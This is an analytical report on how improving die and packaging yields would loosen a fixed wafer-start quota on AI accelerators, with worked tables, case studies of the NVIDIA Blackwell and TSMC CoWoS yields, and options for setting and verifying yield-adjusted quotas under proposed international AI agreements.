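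Line yield and die yield can also move in opposite directions, because factories choose which damaged wafers to scrap. Suppose 95 wafers out of 100 have a die yield of 60% and the other five, damaged in processing, have 10%. If the factory finishes all of them, the average die yield is 57.5%. If it scraps the damaged five, die yield rises to 60%, but the number of good dies per wafer started falls by about 1%. An estimate based on die yield alone would show a gain of about 4%.

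### Dies that miss their speed or power targets

Transistors vary slightly from die to die. Fast ones tend to leak more current, so a die at the fast end of the range may exceed its power limit, while a die at the slow end may not reach the required clock speed. The product can use only the dies in between.

If die speeds follow a normal distribution and the acceptable range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the average, 80% of dies pass. Reducing the standard deviation by a fifth raises the pass rate to 89%, which gives 11% more passing dies. That is nearly as much as the 13% gain in sellable dies from halving a defect density of 0.10 when the fatal area share is 0.3.

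Engineers can also raise yield by centring the average. If it is half a standard deviation off-centre, only about 74% of dies pass, and correcting this brings yield back to 80%. The correction can be as simple as adjusting a recipe, whereas reducing the variation means making many machines behave more alike.

The 80% is an assumption, the same one that helped reconcile Epoch AI's B200 yield with the defect density of N5. The true loss may be smaller, because designers can choose clock speeds and power limits that most of their early dies meet, which leaves fewer dies to gain later. Better transistors might lead to a faster version of the product instead of more accelerators, and F wouldn't count that improvement.

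### The Blackwell mask change

NVIDIA disclosed in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2025 Results*, published in August 2024, that it had changed the mask of its Blackwell GPU "to improve production yield". It had already shipped samples to customers and planned to start ramping up production in the quarter beginning in late October. Its gross margin had fallen from 78.4% to 75.1% in three months, which it attributed mainly to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material and a larger share of new products.

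Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told analysts that the chip had needed no functional changes (Oreskovic, 2024, *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*). In October he said more directly that the chip worked but a design flaw had made the yield low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Reuters, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, says CEO Huang*). He credited TSMC with helping NVIDIA recover.

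None of these statements includes the physical cause. A few weeks before NVIDIA's disclosure, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) had described major problems in reaching high volume. The chip-packaging trade site 3D InCites relayed an explanation from SemiAnalysis, which published that article. The GPU dies and the layers beneath them may have expanded by different amounts when heated, which would warp the package until it failed. NVIDIA reportedly redesigned the die's top metal layers and its bumps, the small contacts that connect it to the package. The redesign gave predictable yields, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

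If this explanation is right, NVIDIA changed the die but mainly improved packaging yield. Many of the original dies would have passed wafer probe and failed only after assembly, which fits Huang's remark that the chip worked. The fix should count once, under whichever yield it improved.

A corrected mask raises yield in a single step, because every wafer printed with it gets the new layout and printing more wafers doesn't correct that layout any further. Factories add the top metal layers near the end of fabrication, so some half-finished wafers could also use the new masks, which would make the jump more abrupt.

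Fitting a learning curve to the jump would give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose a new mask cuts the share of failed packages from 40% to 10% in three months. An exponential through those two points predicts 2.5% after three more months and 0.6% three months after that, but the flaw is already fixed, so that correction can't reduce failures any further. Engineers might find another flaw and correct another mask, but the first correction can't be used to predict when that will happen or how much it will help.

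NVIDIA made the change before volume production, so it would have loosened a cap that began in mid-2024, with the flawed chips as its baseline, but not one that began in 2025.

### What a failed package destroys

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a package taken from a working server. The package contained two dies close to the reticle limit and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI assumes that none of these parts can be recovered if such a package fails its test.

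Epoch AI's cost figures for the B200 are $17,000 per wafer, a 60% die yield and $15 per gigabyte of memory. With those figures and 63 dies per wafer, a failure destroys about $900 of logic dies and $2,900 of memory. The memory costs more, but a wafer quota makes the dies harder to replace.

The dies and memory sit on an interposer, a base layer with fine wiring that connects them. Makers can build the interposer first and attach the dies afterwards, an order known as chip-last. Feng and Ma prefer it because problems in making the interposer then don't waste good dies. Failures while attaching the parts still do. In their model, the share of packages that survive is

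P = bⁿ × s

Here b is the probability of attaching one part successfully, n is the number of parts, and s is the probability of successfully attaching the loaded interposer to the substrate below it. Small improvements in each attachment can raise packaging yield a lot. The B200 has ten parts, so if s is 1, its packaging yield is 80% when 2.2% of attachments fail and 98% when 0.2% fail.

Larger packages need even more reliable attachment. TSMC plans a version of CoWoS for 2028 that holds about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. If each of those 30 parts had the same 0.2% failure rate, packaging yield would be 94%, and each failure would destroy about ten compute dies instead of two.

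### Why two dies don't square the yield

A package with two dies needs both to work. If 60% of dies are good and a factory assembles them without testing, 36% of packages will have two good dies. From 100 dies, the factory would make 50 packages, and 18 would work, even with perfect assembly.

Testing at wafer probe avoids this. The factory discards the 40 bad dies and pairs up the 60 good ones, giving 30 working packages. Output is then proportional to die yield rather than to its square, as in the output formula. If die yield rises from 60% to 75%, output grows by 25%. Without testing, it would grow by 56%, though from a much lower starting point.

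Real tests miss some faults. Suppose wafer probe catches 95% of bad dies. At a 60% die yield, two bad dies in every 100 pass along with the 60 good ones, and about 6% of packages get at least one of them. At a 75% die yield, that falls to about 3%, so output grows by 27% instead of the 25% expected with perfect testing. Some speed and power problems may also appear only when the finished accelerator runs at full load, after its memory is attached.

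Testing the dies does nothing to prevent damage during assembly, so the attachment losses still multiply with the number of parts.

### Is TSMC's 98% the yield of a B200?

Epoch AI assumed a packaging yield between 65% and 95% when it estimated the cost of a B200. In May 2026, TSMC vice president Yuan Li-pen said yields for the company's 5.5-reticle CoWoS were above 98%, according to Focus Taiwan. This package has room for about 5.5 times the area of a single lithography exposure, and by August it was in volume production. Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, said yields were consistently above 98% on several customers' AI products and as high as 99% on some, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

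These are probably versions of the same process at different stages. The B200 uses CoWoS-L, which replaces the single silicon interposer of CoWoS-S with an organic one containing small silicon bridges. The bridges carry the signals between the two compute dies, so the factory has to place them precisely. TSMC lists its first CoWoS-L at 3.5 reticles. The reports of the 98% yield don't name the variant, but a 5.5-reticle package is probably CoWoS-L too, since TSMC offers that variant for larger products.

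If so, TSMC now gets a higher yield on a larger package than Epoch AI assumed for the smaller B200. Larger packages are generally harder to make, so the B200's packaging yield has probably also reached the high nineties. In its work on chip components, Epoch AI also concluded that CoWoS-L improved through 2025, but it still modelled lower yields for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S.

Epoch AI's range expresses uncertainty about the B200, so the two figures are not the start and end of a measured learning curve. Nobody outside the companies knows where between 65% and 95% the yield of the first production packages fell. An improvement to 98% would raise output by 51% if yield started at 65%, and by 3% if it started at 95%.

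The figures may not count the same failures either. Epoch AI's figure counts any package that fails its test, whereas TSMC could report a higher yield by leaving out packages that failed because of another company's faulty memory or substrate. TSMC also sells packaging, so it has an interest in reporting a high yield, but its claim covers several products already in volume production, which makes it more convincing than a result from a test run.

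A high yield on CoWoS doesn't carry over to other packaging processes. Focus Taiwan gives a reported yield of about 90% for EMIB-T, Intel's competing technology. In September 2026, Digitimes reported that Google was considering CoWoS as a backup for a TPU due to enter mass production by the end of 2027, because EMIB-T's substrate yields were lagging. CoWoS also had a difficult start, which the same outlet calls a "0% yield crisis". An accelerator that launches on a new packaging process could therefore gain a lot from improvements in packaging yield, even if TSMC made its dies on a very mature node.

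Packaging yield can also fall. Jun He warned that shortages are leading buyers to use several suppliers, and that the process is harder to control because the suppliers' materials have different mechanical and thermal properties. A new mix of materials could cause the kind of package warping that reportedly affected Blackwell.

### When packaging matters more than defects

Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers of reference dies for a two-die accelerator. Line yield is 98%, the fatal area share is 0.3 and packaging yield is 80%. At a defect density of 0.10 per cm², about 78% of dies are sellable. The table compares halving the defect density with raising packaging yield to 98%.

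| Change | Defects per cm² | Packaging yield | Finished accelerators | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 80% | 19,300 | – |
| Cleaner wafers | 0.05 | 80% | 21,900 | 13% |
| Better packaging | 0.10 | 98% | 23,700 | 22% |
| Both | 0.05 | 98% | 26,800 | 38% |

Raising packaging yield from 80% to 98% adds 22%, because 0.98 ÷ 0.80 is about 1.22. This is more than halving the defect density adds here, because salvage already recovers many of the defective dies, whereas failed packages can't be recovered. Without salvage, halving the defect density would add 50% and packaging would come second. Packaging would also matter much less if its yield started at 95%, since reaching 98% would then add only 3%.

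### Which gains a cap lets through

A cap on wafer starts allows all of these gains, because regulators count each wafer before any of the losses happen. If they counted finished wafers instead, a factory couldn't increase its output by scrapping fewer wafers. A cap on finished accelerators would prevent all of the gains.

A memory shortage limits the gain from die yield more than the gain from packaging yield. If die yield rises by 13%, the maker needs 13% more memory to turn the extra dies into accelerators, and until it gets that memory, the dies may have to wait in storage. If packaging yield rises from 80% to 98%, the maker can build 22% more accelerators from the same amount of memory, because it loses less in failed packages. In August 2026, Jun He named memory and substrates as the main bottlenecks for AI chips.

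## Calculating how much a fixed wafer quota loosens

Suppose the world allowed 100,000 wafer starts a year and used all of them for the 814 mm² reference die. This quota is a little under a third of the roughly 345,000 wafers that the four leading American designers used in 2025. At 63 dies per wafer, it allows 6.3 million dies a year, including defective ones. The loosening factor F depends on how many of those dies work when the cap begins and how many work later.

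To isolate die yield, the calculation holds line yield and packaging yield constant and leaves them out, so the totals are good dies, not finished accelerators. Under the Poisson formula, F then has a short form:

F = exp(u × A × fall in D0)

In this formula, u is the share of the die's area where a defect is fatal, A is the die area (8.14 cm²) and D0 is the defect density. When u is 0.3, each drop of 0.01 defects per cm² in D0 raises output by about 2.5%. Without salvage, u is 1 and the same drop raises output by 8.5%.

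### Three launches

| Illustration | Defects per cm² | Good dies a year, no salvage | F | Sellable dies a year, u = 0.3 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on a mature node | 0.06 to 0.04 | 3.87 to 4.55 million | 1.18 | 5.44 to 5.71 million | 1.05 |
| Launch near mass production | 0.10 to 0.05 | 2.79 to 4.19 million | 1.50 | 4.93 to 5.58 million | 1.13 |
| Launch on an immature line | 0.20 to 0.05 | 1.24 to 4.19 million | 3.4 | 3.87 to 5.58 million | 1.44 |

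The mature launch is closest to NVIDIA's past practice, since its recent accelerators arrived at least two years after their node. Old nodes also stay in use for years; TSMC says N4, an enhanced version of N5, entered its fourth year of volume production in 2025. With a mature launch, yield learning adds about 270,000 sellable dies a year to the 5.44 million that the quota allowed at the start.

In the case of a launch near mass production, the designer adopts a node in its first year. N5 had roughly 0.10 defects per cm² at that stage, by Cutress's reading. AMD may be moving toward such early adoption. According to Epoch AI, its MI450X stacks an N2 die on an N3P die. At N5's early learning rate of about 4% a month, defect density would halve in about a year and a half.

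The nearest real examples of the immature line are Chinese. Tom's Hardware reports that only about one in five of Cambricon's AI chips meets its targets, which is close to the 20% yield that the Poisson formula gives at 0.20 defects per cm² without salvage. The match is partly luck, because Cambricon's failures include chips that miss their frequency or voltage targets.

Huawei's reported yield target suggests how far such a line might improve. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, relay a Financial Times report that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40% and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, which would be a 1.5-fold gain. Epoch AI puts the 910C's dies at about 665 mm². At that size, if the percentages are die yields without salvage, the defect density would have to fall from 0.14 to 0.08. That fall would give 1.6 times as many clean reference dies.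 If the percentages are yields for the finished two-die package, this conversion doesn't work.

A designer who faces a yield of 20% can also choose a smaller die. For the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² to two of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. On a 400 mm² die, cutting defect density from 0.20 to 0.05 per cm² increases good dies per wafer 1.8-fold without salvage and 1.2-fold with it. The 3.4-fold gain therefore requires a designer to put a reticle-sized die on a process with many defects, discard almost every die that has one, and keep the design until defect density falls.

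A world quota would cover a mixture of these cases. Suppose 70% of the wafers go to designs on mature nodes, 25% to designs near mass production and 5% to designs on immature lines, all with u at 0.3. Average output rises from about 52 sellable dies per wafer to 57, so F is 1.08. The immature lines add little because they get so few of the wafers.

### The first four years

The next table follows the launch near mass production year by year. Each defect density is an average for the wafers started in that year. The path assumes that defect density can't fall below 0.04 and that the excess above that floor halves each year.

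| Year | Defects per cm² | Good dies, no salvage | Cumulative | Sellable dies, u = 0.3 | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.79 million | 2.79 million | 4.93 million | 4.93 million |
| 2 | 0.07 | 3.56 million | 6.35 million | 5.31 million | 10.25 million |
| 3 | 0.055 | 4.03 million | 10.38 million | 5.51 million | 15.75 million |
| 4 | 0.0475 | 4.28 million | 14.66 million | 5.61 million | 21.36 million |

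With salvage, output rises by 7.6% between the first year and the second, then by 3.7% and 1.8%. The increases without salvage are 28%, 13% and 6%. In both cases, more than half of the total gain comes in the first step.

This pattern depends partly on the assumed floor. If defect density instead fell by 30% every year with no floor, the annual increases with salvage would be 7.6%, 5.3% and 3.7%. The first increase would still be the largest, but it would make up slightly less than half of the total.

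The gain in the cumulative columns is smaller than the gain in the last year. In year 4, the factory makes 14% more sellable dies than in year 1. Over all four years, it makes 21.4 million, 8% more than the 19.7 million it would have made if yield had never improved. Without salvage, the gains are 53% in year 4 and 31% over the whole period. The cumulative figure is more relevant to the total stock of accelerators, and the annual figure to the rate of production.

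Starting the cap a year later would also shrink the gain. Measured from year 2, output in year 4 is only 6% higher.

### The ceiling

Because no yield can exceed 100%, sellable yield can never raise output by more than this factor while the product's specification stays fixed:

1 ÷ starting sellable yield

With salvage, the ceiling is 1.16 for the launch on a mature node, 1.28 for the launch near mass production and 1.63 for the launch on an immature line. Without salvage, the ceilings are 1.63, 2.26 and 5.1, in the same order.

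This limit is useful because it doesn't depend on a defect density, a yield formula, a theory of learning or a guess about the future.

Reaching the ceiling would take a process with no defects at all, so a more realistic estimate assumes that some fraction of the defects remain. If defects cause all of the loss and the factory halves their density, the Poisson formula gives

F = 1 ÷ √(starting sellable yield)

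The calculation no longer needs die area or fatal area share, because the starting yield already includes their effect. A starting yield of 78% gives 1.13, the same as in the table of launches. The plausible range of die yields for the B200 runs from 60%, which would give 1.29, to 89%, which would give 1.06. A reliable figure for the chip's present yield would remove most of that uncertainty.

The short formula overestimates the gain if much of the starting loss comes from speed failures or other problems that don't decline as defects do.

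### Packaging and fuller versions

Gains in packaging yield multiply the gain in sellable dies. Fuller versions of the die need a separate line, because F counts accelerators and not computing power. This table shows both for the launch near mass production, with salvage:

| Line | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sellable dies | Defect density falls from 0.10 to 0.05 | 1.13 |
| Packaging | Yield rises from 95% to 98% | 1.03 |
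| **Accelerators per wafer start** | | **1.17** |
| Fuller version | Defect-free dies go on sale with all 144 blocks | 1.07 |
| **Active blocks per wafer start** | | **1.25** |

The packaging line uses Epoch AI's range for an established process, 95–99%. Launching on a new packaging process that starts at 80% yield would raise the total for accelerators to 1.38. A process that already yields 98% can gain at most another 2%.

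The line for fuller versions is the most doubtful, because NVIDIA has seldom switched on more blocks as yields improved. Designers who can buy more wafers have little reason to complicate their product range for 7% more blocks. A cap might change that, because selling the perfect dies separately is one of the few ways to get more from the quota without a new design.

### Which inputs matter most

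The sensitivity test changes one input at a time from a baseline in which defect density falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and u is 0.3. F is 1.13 at this baseline.

| Input | Range | F |
|---|---|---|
| Defect density at the start | 0.06 to 0.20 | 1.02 to 1.44 |
| Packaging yield at the start, if it ends at 98% | 98% to 80% | 1.13 to 1.38 |
| Fatal area share | 0.2 to 0.56 | 1.08 to 1.26 |
| Defect density at the end | 0.07 to 0.02 | 1.08 to 1.22 |
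| Share of dies that meet speed and power targets | Stays at 80%, or rises to 89% | 1.13 to 1.26 |
| Die area | 400 to 858 mm² | 1.06 to 1.14 |
| Yield formula | Seeds to Poisson | 1.11 to 1.13 |
| Gross dies per wafer | 63 to 72 | 1.13 |

The starting defect density matters most. The fatal area share, the die area and the fall in defect density have equal weight in the formula for F, since doubling any one of them squares F. NVIDIA publishes its die areas, but nobody outside the companies knows the fatal area share to within a factor of two.

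Uncertainties in the inputs also compound. F is almost 2 with a starting defect density of 0.20 and a fatal area share of 0.56, but less than 1.02 with a starting density of 0.06 and a share of 0.2. The choice of yield formula matters noticeably only on an immature line, where, with salvage, the Seeds formula gives 1.33 and the Poisson formula gives 1.44.

The yield gain here is a one-time 13%. By comparison, Epoch AI finds that the average performance per dollar of AI chip spending has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, largely through new chip generations.

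### Would a cap slow the learning?

All these figures assume that defects fall as fast as they would without a cap. A cap could slow the decline, because engineers learn from wafers and would have fewer to learn from.

For most nodes the effect should be small, since accelerators use a small share of the wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC made about 2.2 million wafers on the N5 family in 2025 and 1.3 million on N3. Even if all 345,000 AI wafers had been N5, they would have made up 16% of that family's output. Apple probably used more N3 wafers than the four AI designers combined. If a cap forced AI designers to give up capacity, some of it would presumably go to phone and computer chips, so the factory might not lose many wafers overall.

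A power law can be used to estimate how much a cap slows yield learning. Suppose a factory has 0.10 defects per cm², lowers that density by 20% each time its cumulative wafer output doubles, and is about to double its output again. Without a cap, the density falls to 0.080. If AI chips make up 10% of the new wafers, and a cap removes half of those and other wafers don't replace them, the density falls to 0.081 and the reference die's sellable output is about 0.2% lower than without the cap. If AI chips make up 80% of the new wafers, the density falls only to 0.086, and the reduction in sellable output is 1.4% with salvage or nearly 5% without.

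The larger share is not realistic today, but AI's share is rising. Nenni reports that TSMC expects to ship eleven times as many AI accelerator wafers in 2026 as in 2022. Phone makers also tend to move to the newest node, so AI chips could come to make up a large part of an older node's production.

These estimates assume that a factory learns as much from a phone wafer as from an AI wafer. Goldberg and colleagues measure experience the same way. They count a supplier's past wafers on a technology equally for all buyers, and add 0.18 of a wafer for each one the supplier made on other technologies. The 0.18 suggests that phone wafers would still add some experience on an older node after the phone makers had moved to another. But the equal weighting is an assumption of the model, and their results don't test whether making phone chips helps a factory learn to make accelerators.

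Some of what a fab learns from one chip certainly doesn't transfer to another, since making phone chips can't reveal a weak spot in an accelerator's layout. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of output, but they found signs that experience carried over from one generation to the next in only two of the seven. They also cite an earlier argument that much learning is specific to one product, because improving the photomasks often improves yield a lot and every product has its own masks. Memory generations differ in process as well as layout, so two chips on the same node should share more learning than two memory generations do.

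The accelerator's own wafers have to provide the data for yield learning, and 100,000 a year, or about 270 a day, is plenty for one design. Detecting a yield difference of one percentage point between two machines takes a little over 600 wafers, which the factory would have in less than three days. If twenty designs shared the quota equally, each would need more than six weeks. A cap is therefore more likely to slow learning on small products than on the accelerators that use most of the wafers.

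### Scarce wafers and the reward for yield

A cap also gives companies a stronger reason to work on yield. Suppose engineers raise the number of sellable dies by 1%, or about 49,000 dies, in the first year of the quota. Without a cap, that improvement would be worth about $17.5 million, because the designer could get the same dies by spending that much on 1,000 more wafers.

With a cap, nobody can buy those wafers. Epoch AI uses a price of $26,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025 and estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make. At those figures, 49,000 more accelerators would bring in an extra $1.1 billion after manufacturing costs, over sixty times the value of the wafers. The comparison assumes that the designer can get the memory and that more supply doesn't lower the price. It also exaggerates how much the cap adds to designers' incentive if factory capacity was already scarce, because they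 would have had much of this incentive before the cap.

Higher yield first benefits the designer, who buys whole wafers, though the foundry's engineers do much of the work to raise it. Under the minimum-yield contracts that Goldberg and colleagues describe, the supplier replaces wafers below the minimum for free, but under a cap the replacements would also count against the quota. Designers would probably offer to pay the foundry for good dies, or for yield above the minimum, so that the foundry would also gain from higher yield.

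TSMC already responds to scarcity in a similar way. Nenni reports that the company uses AI to get more out of its existing factories while it builds new ones, through better scheduling, less downtime and finer tuning of the process. Much of this work increases the number of wafers the same machines can process, which wouldn't help AI designers under a cap on wafer starts, but TSMC could shift some of that effort to improving yield.

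Yield work on the current node would still have to compete for engineers with the next node, a problem Hatch and Mowery found, because a cap on AI wafers wouldn't stop phone makers from wanting a new process. The cap seems more likely to speed up learning than to slow it on a node that many customers share. On a node used almost entirely for AI, having fewer wafers to learn from could cancel the stronger incentive to improve yield.

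### Would designs stay in production longer?

Yield gains accumulate only while a design stays in production. Without a cap, NVIDIA's main accelerators have stayed in production for about three years. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on the H100 and H200 peaked at $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024, two years after the H100's launch, and fell to $0.6 billion by the end of 2025. Spending in 2024 made up 62% of the total for the two chips from 2023 to 2025.

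A wafer quota by itself would probably shorten these lives, because every wafer used for an old design is one that a newer design can't use. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. At 57 sellable dies per wafer, those chips would have taken about 12,000 wafers, or an eighth of a 100,000-wafer quota. A company with a fixed number of wafers would be less willing to build that many chips of an older generation.

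A new design doesn't need to be much better to justify the switch. Suppose the old design has reached 0.05 defects per cm² and the new one would start at 0.10 on a newer node, with the same die size and u at 0.3 for both. A wafer of the old design then yields 1.13 times as many good dies, so the new design must deliver about 13% more computing per die to break even. If it started at 0.20, it would need 44% more. New generations have usually improved by more than that.

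The opposite would happen if an agreement also restricted new chip designs, or if export controls kept a country's designers on old nodes. Designers would then have to keep making their existing chips, and yield would be one of the few things they could still improve. But on the path in the year-by-year table, a design that stayed in production forever after year 4 would gain less than 2% more sellable dies, because defect density would fall only from 0.0475 to its floor of 0.04. If defect density could fall to zero, the gain after year 4 would be 12%.

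## Setting and checking a wafer quota when yield changes

A fixed wafer quota lets output rise as yield improves. The increase is about 13% for a design that launches near mass production and whose makers can salvage many faulty dies. Regulators who want to prevent this increase need either a quota that adjusts for yield or a limit on something other than wafers. The main published proposals for production limits count chips instead of wafers, but they don't discuss yield.

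### What the proposals would count

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit annual chip production to stop a country from building up so much production capacity that it could leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. The limit would still allow replacing old chips and modest expansion. Inspectors would follow production from the fabrication of logic and memory through to final assembly, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The article leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, so it's unclear whether an untested die would count.

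Article VIII could affect yield more directly, because it restricts research on better chip designs and on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips". Read broadly, that might include much of the work that raises yield. A narrow reading would cover only new processes, so engineers could still trace defects to dirty machines.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes national quotas for high-performance chips, modeled partly on American limits on the manufacture of controlled drugs and OPEC's coordination of oil output. The quotas are set in chips, but chipmakers would log each batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipments. Converting logged wafers into an expected number of chips requires a yield figure, which the quota plan doesn't include.

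Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that factory inspections could check that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips. They don't mention yield. They also describe a moratorium on new AI chips, under which yield wouldn't matter because no new AI chips would be made. They think the technology to verify that a factory has shut down is ready, but that inspecting a working one would still take significant effort to put into practice.

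*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds production caps in only two, one by Scher and colleagues and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. It lists factory inspections under three of the other six, although Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe factory audits.

### Four ways to handle yield

Wafers are easier to count than chips. A quota of 100,000 wafers a year covers 6.3 million reference dies, and inspectors can count the wafers without knowing which dies work. The table gives four possible rules, where W is the number of wafer starts allowed each year, T is the number of good dies regulators want to allow, G is gross dies per wafer and Y is sellable yield.

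| Method | Rule | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore yield | W stays fixed | Wafer starts |
| Use the expected mature yield | W = T ÷ (G × mature Y) | Wafer starts and one yield forecast per product |
| Adjust every year | W = T ÷ (G × last measured Y) | Wafer starts and the measured yield of each product |
| Count good dies | Good dies ≤ T | A test result for every die |

A quota that ignores yield gives makers the strongest reason to improve it, because they keep every extra die. But output then rises as yield improves. Regulators who already intend to allow modest expansion might accept a 13% rise over several years, though probably not the much larger rise possible on an immature process.

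Regulators who base a quota on mature yield set it from the start as if the factory had already finished most of its learning. Suppose they want to allow 4.93 million good dies a year, which is what 100,000 wafers give at a yield of 78%, and they expect yield to reach 89%. They would allow about 88,000 wafers. In the first year, those wafers would give 4.34 million good dies, 12% below the limit. Output would reach the limit once yield matured. The maker keeps the benefit of any improvement because the quota stays the same as yield rises.

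This method fails if the yield forecast is wrong. If yield reached 95% instead of the forecast 89%, output would exceed the limit by about 7%. Makers have a reason to argue for a low forecast, because it would give them a larger quota, and they know more about their yields than regulators do.

### A yearly adjustment with numbers

In the third method, regulators set each year's quota from the previous year's measured yield instead of a forecast. The next table applies this method to the earlier example, in which defect density falls from 0.10 to 0.0475 per cm² over four years and the fatal area share is 0.3. The limit is again 4.93 million good dies.

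| Year | Sellable yield | Good dies, fixed quota | Adjusted quota | Good dies, adjusted quota | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 4.93 million | 100,000 wafers | 4.93 million | 0% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 5.31 million | 100,000 wafers | 5.31 million | 7.6% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 5.51 million | 92,900 wafers | 5.12 million | 3.7% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 5.61 million | 89,600 wafers | 5.03 million | 1.8% |

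For year 3, the quota is 4.93 million ÷ (63 × 0.843), or about 92,900 wafers. Because the quota always lags yield by a year, output exceeds the limit each year by exactly that year's rise in yield. Over the four years, the factory makes 3% more good dies than the limit allows, compared with 8% more under a fixed quota. The real lag would be longer than a year, because wafers take months to process and those started in the autumn wouldn't have been tested by January.

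The adjustment also takes away most of the reward for better yield, which economists call a ratchet effect. By the earlier estimate, a 1% improvement in the first year is worth about $1.1 billion to a designer with a fixed quota. Under a yearly adjustment, the designer keeps the extra dies for one year. After that, its quota shrinks by 1%, and it saves only what the 1,000 fewer wafers would have cost, about $17.5 million a year.

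Regulators could weaken the ratchet by adjusting each designer's quota to the average yield of several designers. With five designers of equal size, one that raised its own yield by 1% would lose only about 0.2% of its next quota. But an average works well only if the products are at similar stages. A designer that had just launched on a young node would lose wafers because yields had improved on other companies' older products.

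The other weakness is that a maker gets a larger quota when its measured yield is lower. It can lower that yield while keeping accurate records, because sellable yield depends on the product's specification. At 0.05 defects per cm², about 89% of reference dies qualify for a product that tolerates faulty blocks, but only 67% are perfect. A maker that switched to selling only perfect dies would report the lower figure and get a third more wafers under the formula, even though each die it sold would be more powerful. The rule would therefore have to set both the formula and the specification used to measure yield.

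### Counting good dies instead

If the quota counts good dies, output stays at the limit however yield changes. The maker still has some reason to improve yield, because it can then buy fewer wafers, but the reward is as small as under the yearly adjustment.

The count of good dies depends on what "good" means, and that can change after the test. A die that fails the main specification might later qualify for a lower grade. Dies on finished but untested wafers don't count yet, but their owner could test them at any time, so the rule would also need to cover stocks of untested wafers.

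A limit on good dies also lets wafer capacity grow, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent. With a yield of 60%, a factory could start 130,000 wafers a year and stay within 4.93 million good dies. If yield then rose to 89% and the country left the agreement, the same factory could make 7.3 million. There is a good case for combining a die limit with a wafer quota, which limits capacity but not good output. On a mature node, where yield learning adds only about 5% with salvage, a wafer quota based on expected yield may be enough on its own.

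### What an inspector could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of factories that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. They think physical inspections, including inventory audits and employee interviews, could begin within a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes tracking new production as considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

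Inspectors would check whether the numbers balance from one stage to the next:

| Stage | What should balance |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers still in process |
| Wafer probe | Gross dies on tested wafers = dies passed + dies failed |
| Packaging | Dies passed = dies in working packages + dies in failed packages + dies in stock |

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggests counting wafers with instruments on the production machines or their power supplies. Inspectors could also compare the declared output with purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the factory. Most advanced factories make accelerators on the same lines as phone and computer chips, so inspectors would have to know which wafers carried accelerators. Each design has its own masks, so records of which masks a machine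 used on which wafers would help.

Test records give the yield directly, since the tester logs a result for every die. The totals in a record can add up even if the results are wrong, so inspectors would need to retest some dies on equipment they trust. Retesting would also catch honest mistakes, such as the badly seated probe cards that Leachman and Berglund's survey found.

Wafer maps provide a partial check on the test records. A map with many failures, but no scanned defects or recognisable pattern to explain them, would justify a closer look. Inspectors could also use other products on the same node to roughly estimate the expected yield. At 0.05 defects per cm², the formula gives the reference die a sellable yield of 80% to 92%, depending on the fatal area share.

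Scrap deserves as much attention as good output. At a yield of 78%, the quota of 100,000 wafers leaves nearly 1.4 million rejected dies a year. They would weigh only about two tonnes, so they would be easy to store. Weighing them would help confirm how many there are, but not whether they are defective, because a good die weighs the same as a bad one.

Article V of the draft treaty requires countries to treat broken or defective AI chips as working ones until officials have certified their destruction. If the annex extended this to bare dies, every reject would count as a working die until inspectors saw it destroyed. Baker suggests having inspectors and cameras present when a facility destroys chips, or making owners store discarded chips until they are obsolete. Storage also helps with checking yield, because inspectors can retest the rejects later.

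The last check is on packaged units, which can carry serial numbers. Counting the memory stacks used provides an independent check. A B200 needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make such memory. If a packaging plant used 8 million stacks on B200s, it attempted about a million packages and should have taken in about two million compute dies.

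### The gap between wafers and chips

If regulators count only wafers, they have to calculate how many good dies those wafers produced, and any error in the yield carries over:

uncertainty in good dies = W × G × error in Y

If regulators' yield estimate is off by five percentage points, their count of good dies from 100,000 wafers with 63 gross dies each will be off by 100,000 × 63 × 0.05, or 315,000 dies. That is enough for 157,500 accelerators with two dies each. If the true yield is 80% but regulators believe it is 75%, they expect 4.73 million good dies when there are 5.04 million. If they overestimate the yield instead, they would search for chips that never existed.

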